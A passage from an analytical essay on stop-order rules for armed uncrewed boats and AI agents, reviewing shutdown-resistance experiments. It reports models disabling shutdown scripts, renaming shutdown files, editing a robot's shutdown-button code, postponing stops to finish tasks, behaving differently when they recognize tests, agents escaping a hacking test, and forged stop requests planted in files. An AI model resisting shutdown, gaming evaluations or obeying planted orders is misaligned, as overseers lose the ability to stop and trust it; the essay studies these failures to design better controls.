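The better default doesn't depend on *q*. Whenever an answer might not come, the boat should do what would be best with no operator. If a crew is at risk, that means firing when the contact is at least 83 percent likely to be hostile, and the threshold rises to 96 percent if no crew is at risk. In this game, a veto rule can suit an escort while a consent rule suits an empty boat, even with the same gun and the same contact.

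If the game's designer adds a reward of 80 points for the empty boat's own survival, a successful shot gains 100 instead of 20. The boat then makes the same calculation as an escort protecting sailors, and firing alone appears to be worth 40, although it is still worth −32 by the navy's real values.

These results depend on several generous assumptions, including that waiting has no downside. If the delay halves the chance that a shot will stop the attacker, waiting to protect a crew is better than firing at once only if the operator answers at least about nine times in ten, whichever default the boat uses.

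Another assumption is that the operator is always right. In the 1999 automation-bias experiment, students followed wrong advice about 65 percent of the time. If the operator approved mistaken shots at friends at that rate, waiting would be worth 57.5*q* when there is a crew to protect and the default is to hold fire, and *q* would have to exceed 0.70. For an empty boat, waiting would be worth −14.5*q*, so the navy would do better to leave the gun off.

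Another assumption is that the operator is equally likely to answer whether the contact is hostile or friendly, but a real attacker may jam the link. Suppose answers arrive half the time when the contact is hostile and nine times in ten when it is friendly. Silence then raises the probability of an attack from 90 to about 98 percent, which is high enough to justify firing even from an empty boat. A machine that reasoned this way would be more likely to fire whenever it lost contact with its operator, so an ordinary radio fault during an encounter could lead it to kill someone.

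The most fragile assumption is that the machine's estimate is sound. Suppose the software on the empty boat puts the chance that a contact is hostile at 99 percent when it is really 90. It calculates that firing on its own is worth 14.8 points and that waiting is worth 19.8*q*, so it stops waiting once *q* falls below about 0.75. An agent that defers only because its calculation favors deferring will stop deferring when it becomes overconfident, which is when it most needs correction. The default and the response to a stop order should therefore be fixed rules that the machine's estimates cannot change.

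## Writing a self-defense permission that yields to a stop order

The Pentagon is already looking for boats that will need such fixed rules. On October 19, 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for armed uncrewed vessels that the navy could accept losing and that could be ready within 120 days. Johnston (2026), in *Pentagon Launches 120-Day “Sprint” to Field Counter-UAS Armed USVs*, reports that the vessels must detect, track and engage low-flying drones and helicopters more than three nautical miles away, using existing weapons such as Hellfire and Stinger missiles. People would supervise the weapons, but the vessels must work even where communications are poor or absent.

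A rule-writer can borrow from older weapons for these boats, and from the boats for software agents, but only where the machines are alike.

### How far a weapon resembles an AI agent

An automatic gun and an AI agent can both finish acting before a supervisor can check what they are doing. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law provides for stopping dangerous machines, describes a hypothetical agent that sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand what the agent does by default, just as a navy decides whether a gun fires or holds fire when no one answers.

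Both machines also have to tell friend from enemy. In July 2026, some 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a test of their hacking skills, and about 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face shut the intruders out before anyone had identified them, and OpenAI established four days later that they were its own agents. A defender that struck back at the apparent source could have damaged systems whose owners did not know an attack was under way.

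The comparison is weaker when it comes to resisting shutdown. Phalanx has no model of its operators, so it cannot work out who might switch it off or how to stop them. Perez points out that a train resists stopping only through momentum. Volkswagen's cars cheated on emissions tests, but people at the company had planned the deception. A capable AI agent can itself model the mechanism meant to stop it and plan a way around it.

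A gun's targets are also easier to define than attacks on a software agent, since Phalanx needs only a few conditions on path and speed. An attack on a software agent can look just like maintenance, because either an intruder or the agent's owner may end its processes, revoke its passwords or cut its network connection.

Finally, a ship's gun operates under a captain, a watch team and rules of engagement, and investigators step in after a disaster. An AI agent's developer, its user and the company that runs its servers may each be able to stop only part of it. Perez had two language models classify reports from a public database of AI incidents. In about 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents analyzed, no one stopped the system. Where a way to stop the system could have existed but did not, cases involving physical harm or autonomous agents mostly lacked the technical means, while other cases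 mostly lacked the legal authority. The database collects reported harms, so these figures do not describe AI use in general.

The Pentagon's weapons directive does not supply the missing institution because it excludes autonomous "cyberspace capabilities." An agent that defends a military network therefore falls outside the policy that governs the boat.

The comparison therefore fits the controller that fires the boat's weapon but fits the software that plans its patrol poorly. A designer can copy the fixed conditions of a point-defense gun, but has to assume that the planning software may produce plans that get around them.

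### Four ranked rules

The following specification covers one armed boat sailing alone. The boat carries short-range missiles and rockets, and an AI planner directs its patrol. A lower rule never overrides a higher one.

1. When a valid stop order arrives, the boat stops firing and locks its weapons, whatever else is happening.
2. The boat never fires on its own at people, at craft that may have people aboard, or at friendly units. It never attacks, blocks or deceives its operators, and it never interferes with the equipment that carries their orders.
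3. Within an area and a period that an officer has set, the boat may fire at a missile, attack drone or explosive drone boat that is attacking it, if it cannot avoid the attack by other means.
4. The boat carries out its patrol.

Stop orders come first because the sender may have information that the boat lacks. The same principle applies to ordinary machinery, where an international standard that Perez cites requires an emergency stop to "override all other functions". Without this priority for stop orders, a designer might copy the exception that lets air-defense crews shoot back under weapons hold, and the boat would keep firing when its commander most needed it to stop.

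If the designer instead set a large penalty for missing a stop order, the planner would still risk missing one whenever the expected gain was larger than the expected penalty. Suppose a patrol can earn at most 100 points and loses 1,000 for missing a stop order. A shortcut behind a headland gains 60 points but blocks the radio, with a 5 percent chance that the boat will miss an order. The expected penalty is only 50 points, so the planner takes the shortcut. If the designer raises the penalty to 10,000, the planner rejects that shortcut but accepts one with the same gain and a 0.5 percent chance of a missed order.

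Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, conclude that evading shutdown would have to be infinitely worse than failing at any task. They therefore rank outcomes first by whether the system evades shutdown and use task success only to break ties, so no amount of success can make up for evading a stop.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gets a similar ranking from finite numbers. The agent has five separate scores, in descending order of weight: deferring to a person, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. If the task score can never be larger than *B* in either direction, one condition that keeps deference on top is:

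α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + *B*α₅

Here α₁, α₃, α₄ and α₅ are the weights on deference, truth, caution and the task. If the last three weights are 22, 21 and 1, and *B* is 10, the weight on deference must exceed 22 + 10.5 + 10, or 42.5. The method depends on the cap, because no finite weight on deference is large enough if the task can be worth any amount.

Neither scheme suits the boat without changes. Nayebi's agent earns its top score by waiting for a person before it acts. That is a consent rule, and a missile would hit a boat built this way while it waited. A planner that gave strict priority to avoiding every small risk of missing an order would never leave the pier, because any voyage might break the radio. The first rule avoids both problems because it takes effect only when a valid order arrives, and a separate circuit carries it out.

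The second rule covers harm that operators may not notice in time to stop. It would prevent the attack on the communication tower in Colonel Hamilton's thought experiment and keep the boat from shooting at a friendly aircraft sent to destroy it after it went out of control. It also forbids the boat to switch off its receiver, send false reports, or leave radio coverage on a route that no officer has approved. The headland shortcut is therefore forbidden, whatever it would earn.

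Two rules make these exclusions usable with imperfect sensors. If the boat cannot determine whether a craft has people aboard, it must treat the craft as crewed. It also may not count a craft's failure to answer an identification query as evidence of hostility, which the crews did before the Tornado and *Gettysburg* shootdowns.

This specification makes the boat less independent than the Pentagon may want. The threats in the Pentagon's request include attack helicopters and fast boats, which usually carry crews, so an operator would have to approve each shot at them. The ban on attacking friendly units, operators and the command link applies even to shots an operator has approved.

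Self-defense comes third. It is permitted because a missile may leave no time for an operator to answer, and the permission ends when the attack ends. The boat gets no reward for surviving, which removes one reason to shoot early or to chase an attacker that has turned away. Because self-defense ranks above the mission, the planner cannot broaden the permission to help the patrol, for example by classifying a fishing boat as a threat because it blocks the sensors.

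The mission ranks last because a patrol can be repeated. If following the first three rules means the boat can't continue, it abandons the patrol and reports why. Under this ranking, a mission's value can't justify taking a forbidden shot or delaying a shutdown.

### A stop order during an attack

Two attack drones approach the boat at 50 meters a second. The boat has already fired a laser-guided rocket at one of them when a valid stop order arrives. The other drone is two kilometers away and will reach the boat in 40 seconds.

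The boat locks its launcher at once, then reports the approaching drones to the operator. In 40 seconds, the operator may be able to confirm that the drones are hostile and get the responsible officer to release the weapon. If no one does, the boat can still turn away or launch decoys, because the order stopped only its weapons. Obeying the order may lose the boat, but it also keeps the boat from firing on drones that may belong to an ally.

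The rocket already in the air needs its own instructions. It follows a laser spot, so the boat may be able to steer it onto empty water, whereas no one can recall a Stinger, which guides itself. Cutting all the boat's power could leave the rocket unguided. Perez describes the same problem in chemical plants, which operators have to shut down in a planned sequence because an abrupt shutdown can cause an explosion or a toxic release. The boat should lock the launcher, direct the rocket away and then cut power, with a fixed time limit so that a slow shutdown does not become permission to continue.

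When the boat is screening a crewed destroyer, sailors may die if it stops firing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends graded interventions for AI agents, from slowing or pausing them to isolating or terminating them. The boat could similarly accept two orders, one to stop all firing and another to stop all firing except at missiles heading for a crewed ship. The officer who knows why the firing must stop would choose between them, so the boat would not have to guess what the officer meant.

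### An attack during lost link

If the link fails, the boat's renewable permission to fire runs out within seconds. If a missile appears before then, the boat may shoot. Once the permission expires, the boat can still maneuver and launch decoys, but its weapons stay locked.

The Pentagon wants boats that have human supervision and can work without reliable communications. A boat can meet both requirements if it locks its weapons when it loses contact but keeps sailing and watching, although jamming then leaves it unable to shoot back. A navy that wants the boat to defend itself during hours without contact should submit it for senior review.

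The link may also fail because the controlling ship has sunk. The US Navy first deployed an uncrewed surface vessel alongside a carrier strike group in October 2026, and Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises the question of what happens to such vessels after that loss. One answer is to name a successor before they sail and give that officer separate credentials. Until the successor takes control, the vessel should treat the loss like any other lost link and not extend its own authority to fire.

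### An order to accept destruction

An operator may order the boat to let a missile hit it, for example because the boat is drawing the missile away from a crewed ship or because its only clear shot would pass over a ferry. The first rule then requires the boat to hold fire, and no other rule gives it a reason to put its own survival above the order. The boat reports that it expects to be hit and complies.

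An order to stay in the missile's path, or to sink itself, goes further than a stop order. Because it is irreversible, a second officer should have to confirm it. The order to hold fire should still take effect at once. An enemy with stolen credentials could order the boat to hold fire and then destroy it, but the navy is buying these vessels expecting to lose some.

### The same rules for a software agent

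For example, an AI agent that runs a company's servers may defend them and itself against intruders, but it must accept shutdown by the company.

| Rule | Armed boat | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stop order | A separate circuit locks the weapons | Separate systems revoke the agent's passwords and cut its connections |
| Fixed exclusions | People, friendly units, operators and the command link | The owner's accounts, the shutdown controls, the logs and other people's computers |
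| Self-defense | Shots at listed missiles and drones | Listed steps that people can reverse, such as blocking a connection or isolating a file |
| Mission | The patrol | Ordinary work on the servers |

The owner can enforce a stop because an AI model only produces output. As Perez explains, a conventional program uses its passwords and connections to turn that output into actions. If the owner removes them, the program cannot carry out any of the model's instructions.

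Stopping software is harder than locking a launcher, however, because the software's parts may be in several places. The program can restart on another server, and instructions it has already sent may still take effect. The stop has to reach every copy of the agent and every helper agent it has created. Halting them does not undo changes they have already made. The Singapore Consensus makes whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for reversing those changes when necessary.

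A separate system should check the stop order, as on the boat, so that the agent does not decide who its owner is. In a case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. Even a valid shutdown order should stop the agent without deleting its files or giving anyone new rights.

The second rule needs an addition that the boat does not need, because an owner's shutdown can look exactly like an intrusion, while a missile looks nothing like a stop order. The agent must never treat the loss of its own access as an attack to resist. An intruder could exploit this by cutting off the agent's access, so the company needs a separate defense that does not depend on the agent.

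For self-defense, the list should contain actions rather than enemies, because new attacks appear too quickly to list. Hugging Face's response shows that a defender can stop an intrusion without identifying the attacker, so the agent doesn't need to attack computers outside the company. The agent should also get approval before locking out human users, since a nurse who loses access to patient records may be unable to treat someone safely. Perez proposes delaying irreversible effects, for example by keeping deleted files recoverable and holding payments before they settle, which limits what a mistaken defense can destroy.

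Ordinary work has the lowest priority, so the agent may not postpone a shutdown to finish a task. If stopping halfway could damage a database, engineers should write a short closing sequence beforehand.

An attacker who breaks in may also change the agent. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever violate its safety rules, though checks over a limited number of steps are possible. After an intrusion, the company should therefore restore the agent from a clean copy it could not access, rather than rely on the agent's report that it is sound.

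### Orders a machine should refuse

In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine that always obeys may be unsafe. In one of their examples, a robot guide dog should refuse when a blind person tells it to cross at a green light while a driver is running the red. They want machines to give reasons for refusing, and they want people to be able to overrule some refusals but not others.

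Under their proposal, a user can overrule a machine that refuses because an order is unethical, illegal or dangerous to the user. If the order would damage the machine, the user can overrule it only in an emergency. The user cannot overrule a refusal that protects other people, because those people have not agreed to the risk.

All ten of their examples concern requests to do something, such as driving off-road, sending phishing emails or cleaning a floor. But the argument about bystanders could also apply to stop orders. A driverless car that stops on a railway crossing endangers the people on the next train, and an escort that holds fire may leave sailors unprotected. The argument would imply that both machines should refuse to stop and that no one should be able to overrule them.

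This depends on the machine identifying the danger correctly. In 2003, the Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as a missile. If it had been able to refuse an order to hold fire because a missile was threatening its crew, the same mistake would have led it to refuse the order. Refusing to act, as the guide dog does when it stays on the curb, is usually safer than refusing to stop, which for a weapon means continuing to fire.

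The boat can therefore use responsible non-compliance for orders to fire. If an operator orders it to shoot at friendly sailors in the water, it should refuse and explain why. It may also object to an order to stop, but only after locking its weapons.

Perez argues that an agent should have no say in whether a valid stop order binds it and no way to disable the mechanism that enforces the order. Instructions and training alone are not reliable enough, because a model can weigh an instruction against its other aims. The Singapore Consensus similarly recommends placing shutdown controls outside the agent's "reasoning loop".

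A system that yields to a stop order can still account for the danger of stopping suddenly. For example, when a court halts dangerous operations, US workplace safety law provides for them to stop in a "safe and orderly manner." Similarly, a car's stop sequence could move it off a railway crossing before it halts. Engineers would write and test this sequence in advance and give it a time limit, so the car would not decide during the emergency whether to obey.

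External controls can fail too. In 2017, investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that could reprogram the plant's safety shutdown controllers. They discovered the malware only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. A second, independent way to stop the boat would reduce this risk. Neither stop control would help if the planner's reports misled the operator into thinking no stop was needed, so the second rule also forbids false reports.

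Slavkovik and colleagues would require a person who overrules a machine to show authority and accept liability. Requiring authority suits stop orders, but requiring the officer to accept liability could cause hesitation during the few seconds when a stop would help. The boat should obey first and record who sent the order. If the stop was a mistake and sailors died, an inquiry can examine the officer's decision and the choices of those who designed the order.

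## Testing whether the stop order still works

A stop order that works in an uncrewed boat's sea trials can fail after the next software update, and weapons testers have rules for catching such failures. An AI planner that obeys a stop order in the laboratory may also disobey one on patrol. AI researchers have begun to measure this problem, but they disagree about what their experiments mean.

### What the directive asks of testers

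The testing rules in the Department of Defense directive apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, including those exempt from senior approval. Testers have to:

- use realistic conditions, with adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures;
- analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior", which no one designed into the weapon;
- check that later changes have not degraded "critical safety features";
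- identify any new operating states that a software change creates;
- confirm that AI algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data".

An operating state is the weapon's status at a given moment, such as locked or firing. A state transition matrix lists which states can lead to which others. If an update adds or revises a state, the Pentagon's operational test office can order tests of the weapon's behavior in that state. If the update changes the matrix, the whole weapon may have to repeat operational testing.

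The directive does not define "critical safety features", so a program office should name the stop order as one in its test plan. It also sets no deadline for reprogramming. For weapons that go to senior review, officials must see proof that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough for "timely correction" of unintended behavior. A gun exempt from senior review does not need this proof, although the general rule on reprogramming still covers any AI in it. Each quick fix could also break the stop order.

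### An update that loses the stop order

Suppose the gun on an uncrewed boat has three states, and its software handles stop orders separately in each one. Radar keeps losing attacking drones behind waves, so engineers add a fourth state, "coasting". In this state the gun pauses but stays aimed along the drone's predicted path for three seconds, and resumes firing if the drone reappears.

| State | Normal next state | After a stop order |
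|---|---|---|
| Locked | Watching, once an officer releases the gun | Locked |
| Watching | Firing, if a target meets the conditions | Locked |
| Firing | Watching, if the target is destroyed; coasting, if the radar loses it | Locked |
| Coasting (new) | Firing, if the target reappears; watching, after three seconds | No entry |

The programmers forgot to specify what a stop order does while the gun is coasting, so the software discards the order. If the drone reappears a second later, the gun fires on it despite the order.

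The old tests would miss this fault because they send the stop order only in the watching and firing states, where it still works. Sending the order at random moments is only slightly better. If the gun coasts for three seconds in a ten-minute trial, one order has a 0.5 percent chance of exposing the fault, and testers would need about 600 trials for a 95 percent chance of finding it. The matrix exposes it immediately because the new row has an empty cell. To confirm the fault, testers put the gun into the coasting state, send the order, make the drone reappear and see whether the gun fires.

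A separate circuit that cuts the firing power in every state would prevent this failure. Testers should still run the trial, because the same update may have changed how the order reaches the circuit.

### Thirteen models and a shutdown script

Because no one can draw such a table for a planner built on a large language model, researchers place the model in a situation where someone tries to stop it, repeat the trial many times and count the results.

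Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They gave 13 models a list of math problems, and each model fetched the problems one at a time by running a small program. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems, for example by disabling the script.

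Thorstad, who reviews the study, reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When the researchers added that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when they told it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

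Thorstad doubts that these figures support fears of catastrophe. They come from one study of one harmless task, and after the first clarification most of the resistance came from a single model. He suggests that the results for the other 12 models may count against the idea that resistance is widespread. His criticism is fair when applied to a general claim about AI, but for a navy choosing a planner, the most useful finding is that the models differ. Two of the three most resistant models became almost fully compliant after one sentence of instruction and the third did not, so the navy can learn little about one model by testing another.

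### Survival, or an unfinished task

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* presented the Palisade results as a possible "survival drive". Rajamanoharan and Nanda, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, tested a simpler explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They suspected that the models had conflicting instructions, to solve the problems and to accept shutdown, and that it was unclear which took priority.

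They built a similar environment and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each version. A run counted as compliant only if the model's very next step was to request the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown.

| Version | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown interrupts the task, with no earlier instruction about it | 7% |
| The user warns beforehand that a shutdown message may appear and the model must comply | 84% |
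| The user adds that shutdown takes precedence, and explains how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No added instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The explanation of how to comply mattered because the model sometimes did nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept shutdown. The clearer instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, over 500 runs each.

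The 7 percent figure is not directly comparable with Palisade's rates, because Google DeepMind counted any delay as a failure, including an attempt to save work or submit answers early, while Palisade counted only successful resistance. Some failures in the second version were more serious, though. The model tried to rename the shutdown file or remove the permission that let the file run. Google DeepMind's stricter measure suits a weapon better, because a gun that finishes one more task before it locks has failed to follow the order, whatever the reason.

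Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed to find a survival drive. They agree that the models resist largely to finish the task, but they dispute how much the clearer wording proves. In Palisade's environment, some models still resisted after being told that shutdown took precedence. The researchers also argue that there are so many prompts to try that one can usually be found to remove any given behavior. When Google's researchers ran Palisade's clarified prompts in Google's environment, those prompts also worked less well than Google's own.

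A critic who commented on the Google post argued that an unfinished task gives a model a reason to avoid shutdown in almost any job, so an instruction that outweighs this reason in one setting does not remove it from others. One of the post's authors replied that the results show only a model trying to finish its assigned job and are not evidence that training has produced a general tendency toward self-preservation.

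On the narrow question of survival, Google's researchers have the better evidence, since even the prospect of being wiped and replaced did not change behavior. But the critic's point matters more to anyone testing a weapon, because a boat that keeps firing to complete its patrol is as dangerous as one that fires to save itself. Its designers also cannot foresee every situation in which the instruction to finish the patrol will conflict with the instruction to stop when ordered.

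If a system obeys the stop order in all *n* independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. After 1,000 trials without a failure, for example, the system could still ignore about three orders in every thousand. This estimate applies only to situations like those in the trials.

### A robot dog with a shutdown button

Palisade Research then ran a test with a robot, described in its *Technical Report*, posted in February 2026. A language model had to patrol a room by controlling a robot dog with a camera. Pressing a large red button in the room, labeled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would turn the robot off at its next action. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, such as by changing the code that carried it out.

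Resistance to shutdown occurred in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. The two results do not conflict, because with only ten trials, the true rate on the robot could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made resistance less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

The experiment resembles an armed boat more closely than the math problems did, because it involves a patrol, a camera and a person giving a visible stop order. Its most useful lesson is about the design of the button. The model could edit the button's code and had time to do so between the press and the robot's next action. If the button had worked through a separate circuit that acted at once, the same attempt would have failed.

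### Newer models and a signed order

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), the largest shutdown test of 2026, covers newer models than earlier tests did and adds a way for a model to check who is telling it to stop. The researchers took recordings of AI agents working on software tasks, cut each one off partway and inserted a stop request. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask the surrounding program to verify the request's digital signature. Seven models were tested on 150 tasks or recorded sessions, with six wordings and ten interruption points for each, for a total of 63,000 trials.

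The models failed to stop in 0.8 and 3.6 percent of trials on two sets of benchmark tasks, and in 1.4 percent of trials using recorded sessions with real developers. Failure rates varied much more between models than between these settings. The table shows results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. For the last column, the researchers ran a separate trial without the signature check and hid forged stop requests in files and query results that the agent read while working.

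| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped by a forged request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

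Grok 4.6 almost always stopped when it could check the signature. Grok 4 stopped far less often in the Palisade study, but the two tests differ too much to measure the improvement. Anthropic's Fable 5 improved most with the signature check. Without the check, it ignored nearly a quarter of genuine requests but obeyed almost no forged ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed nearly all requests of both kinds. Gemini would therefore look safer than Fable 5 in a test that omitted the check and sent only genuine orders, even though an enemy could stop it with a line of text in a file.

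In the developer sessions, 61 percent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, verified one request and then postponed the shutdown because its finished work was "unsubmitted". When warned that it had used 95 percent of its budget and must stop, it decided to apply its fix quickly before the budget ran out. These failures support the view that models resist mainly to finish their tasks. Some failures were closer to clumsiness, since in almost a fifth of those in developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but sent the command to postpone.

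Without the signature check, the agent silently carried on in 77 percent of the failures on the two benchmarks, neither refusing nor postponing. An operator who relied on the agent to announce a refusal would have missed these failures.

The timing of the stop order also affected whether models complied. In one set of tasks, DeepSeek failed to stop in 1.6 percent of trials when the order came early and 6.1 percent when it came near the end, when the model was more often close to finishing. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's failure rate fell from 21.6 percent for early orders to 2.9 percent for late ones, largely because it became less likely to call the order suspicious. A tester who always interrupts at the halfway point would miss both patterns.

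Biyani and colleagues point out that their method tests only what an agent does once the stop order arrives. An agent that talked its operator out of sending the order would get a perfect score. The researchers also gave the agents their goals, so the results don't show how an agent would respond if it had learned harmful goals in training. A reply of "terminate" is only text and does not prove that the program has stopped running or will stay off.

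### When the model can tell it is a test

A language model, unlike a gun, might behave better when it is being tested, and developers report that their models often recognize tests. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 did so at significant rates, and did not always mention it in its visible reasoning. According to Perez, Fable 5 is the same model with added filters, so Fable's excellent score above comes from a model that often recognizes tests. Anthropic also reported that its Sonnet 5 model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

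A test can mislead in either direction. A model may behave well because it is under evaluation or, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes, badly because it recognizes a simulation in which its actions have no consequences. Google's researchers saw signs of the second. In 89 percent of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to comply despite a warning about shutdown, its reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

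Suppose, as a worst case, that a planner always obeys stop orders when it recognizes a test, and that it recognizes nine tests in ten. If it ignores 5 percent of stop orders on patrol, testers will see it ignore only 0.5 percent. If it passes 1,000 trials without a failure, only about 100 of those trials are evidence of how it behaves on patrol, so its failure rate there could be 3 percent instead of 0.3 percent. If it recognizes every test, no number of passes can show whether it obeys stop orders on patrol.

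It is unclear how closely real models resemble this worst case. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of models that control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of episodes in which its reasoning expressed suspicion of a test and in 39 percent of the others. Suspicion may not have caused this gap, because a blatant hazard is both easier to avoid and more likely to look staged. Suspicion also did not always lead the model to act safely. In one episode, it reasoned that refusing might be the desired response in a simulated test, then guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured.

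Experiments that manipulate awareness have also produced conflicting results, according to the literature review in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). In one, adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. In another, on open-weight reasoning models, the same kind of change had at most a small effect on their answers. Such results are hard to interpret partly because "awareness" covers several abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which ability was measured.

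Training can add to the problem. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI in which training against scheming (the covert pursuit of unapproved goals) reduced covert behavior but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the models getting better at recognizing tests.

Tests are more useful when they are realistic. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to rate, from 0 to 1, how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The benchmark tasks with a stop request scored about 0.95 and 0.98, and the developer sessions scored 0.79. Genuine transcripts from everyday use averaged 0.81, so the judges found the developer sessions about as realistic as genuine use. The tested model, however, may notice different clues than these judges did.

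### Known states and sampled behavior

Weapons testers start with a list of the states a platform can be in and try to cover all of them. When a test fails, engineers can trace the failure to a line of code or a wire, and once they have fixed it the same test should pass every time. Model testers have no such list, and their result is a failure rate. The failures they count may have no single cause that anyone can repair.

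Ten settings that can each be on or off give a controller 1,024 possible states and about a million possible transitions between them, which automated tools can check. A language model has far more possible inputs, because its response depends on all the text it is given. If its vocabulary has 100,000 word fragments, there are 10 to the power of 5,000 possible texts of just 1,000 fragments. Nearly all are gibberish, but the rest are still far too many to test.

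The directive accounts for part of this difficulty by calling for analysis of unanticipated behavior and of adversaries who adapt. But its retesting rules depend on testers being able to identify a new operating state when an update creates one. An update that replaces the language model in a boat's planner may leave the table of states unchanged but alter how the planner responds in every state. The shutdown figures for Fable 5 may not hold for Fable 5.2, a later version that *SayDo* tested, even if the surrounding software is identical.

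Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* acknowledges that research on model behavior mostly produces "existence proofs", which show that a model can behave in a certain way under certain conditions but reveal little about how often it will do so elsewhere. Palisade also warns that behavior becomes a less reliable sign of a model's motives as the model gets better at recognizing its situation.

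### What a combined test would need

On a boat with a conventional gun controller and an AI planner, the military method suits everything except the planner. Testers should put the controller and the stop circuit into every listed state, send a valid stop order in each, and accept no failures. They should repeat this during a simulated attack and with a weak radio link, then check that the gun stays locked until the responsible officer releases it. The law gives little guidance on that release. Perez surveyed 40 legal and policy instruments on AI and found that only seven contain binding requirements for stopping a system, and that none fully sets out when operation may resume.

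Next, testers should replace the planner with one instructed or trained to keep the gun firing. If the circuit still locks the gun, the result doesn't depend on any model behaving well, so it doesn't matter whether the planner can detect the test. This is the best available answer to test awareness, but it works only for controls that the planner cannot reach. The test doesn't show whether the real planner will report honestly or stay within radio range.

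Testers have to rely on sampling for those. They can replay recordings of real patrols, insert genuine and forged orders at many points, and vary the wording. They should also give the planner chances to interfere before any order arrives, such as a dummy copy of the shutdown code it could edit or a contact it could leave out of a report. Delay, silence and false reports should count as failures. Testers should publish how often the planner seemed to recognize the test and give separate results for runs in which it did not, though a planner that hides its awareness would still distort those results.

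Stop drills in service would provide better evidence. An operator can send a real stop order without warning during an ordinary patrol and see what the boat does. Because the order is genuine, the planner has no signs of a test to detect. Each drill takes only a few minutes from the boat's work, so a navy could run drills often, as long as it avoids waters where an attack is likely.

Each new version of the planner, its instructions or its tools needs the full set of tests again, with pass marks that someone outside the program has set in advance. Updating the planner and the stop circuit separately is safer. If the planner ignores 3 orders in 1,000 and the circuit independently fails on 1 in 1,000, both will fail on about 3 orders in a million. But a faulty update to both could make them fail at the same time.
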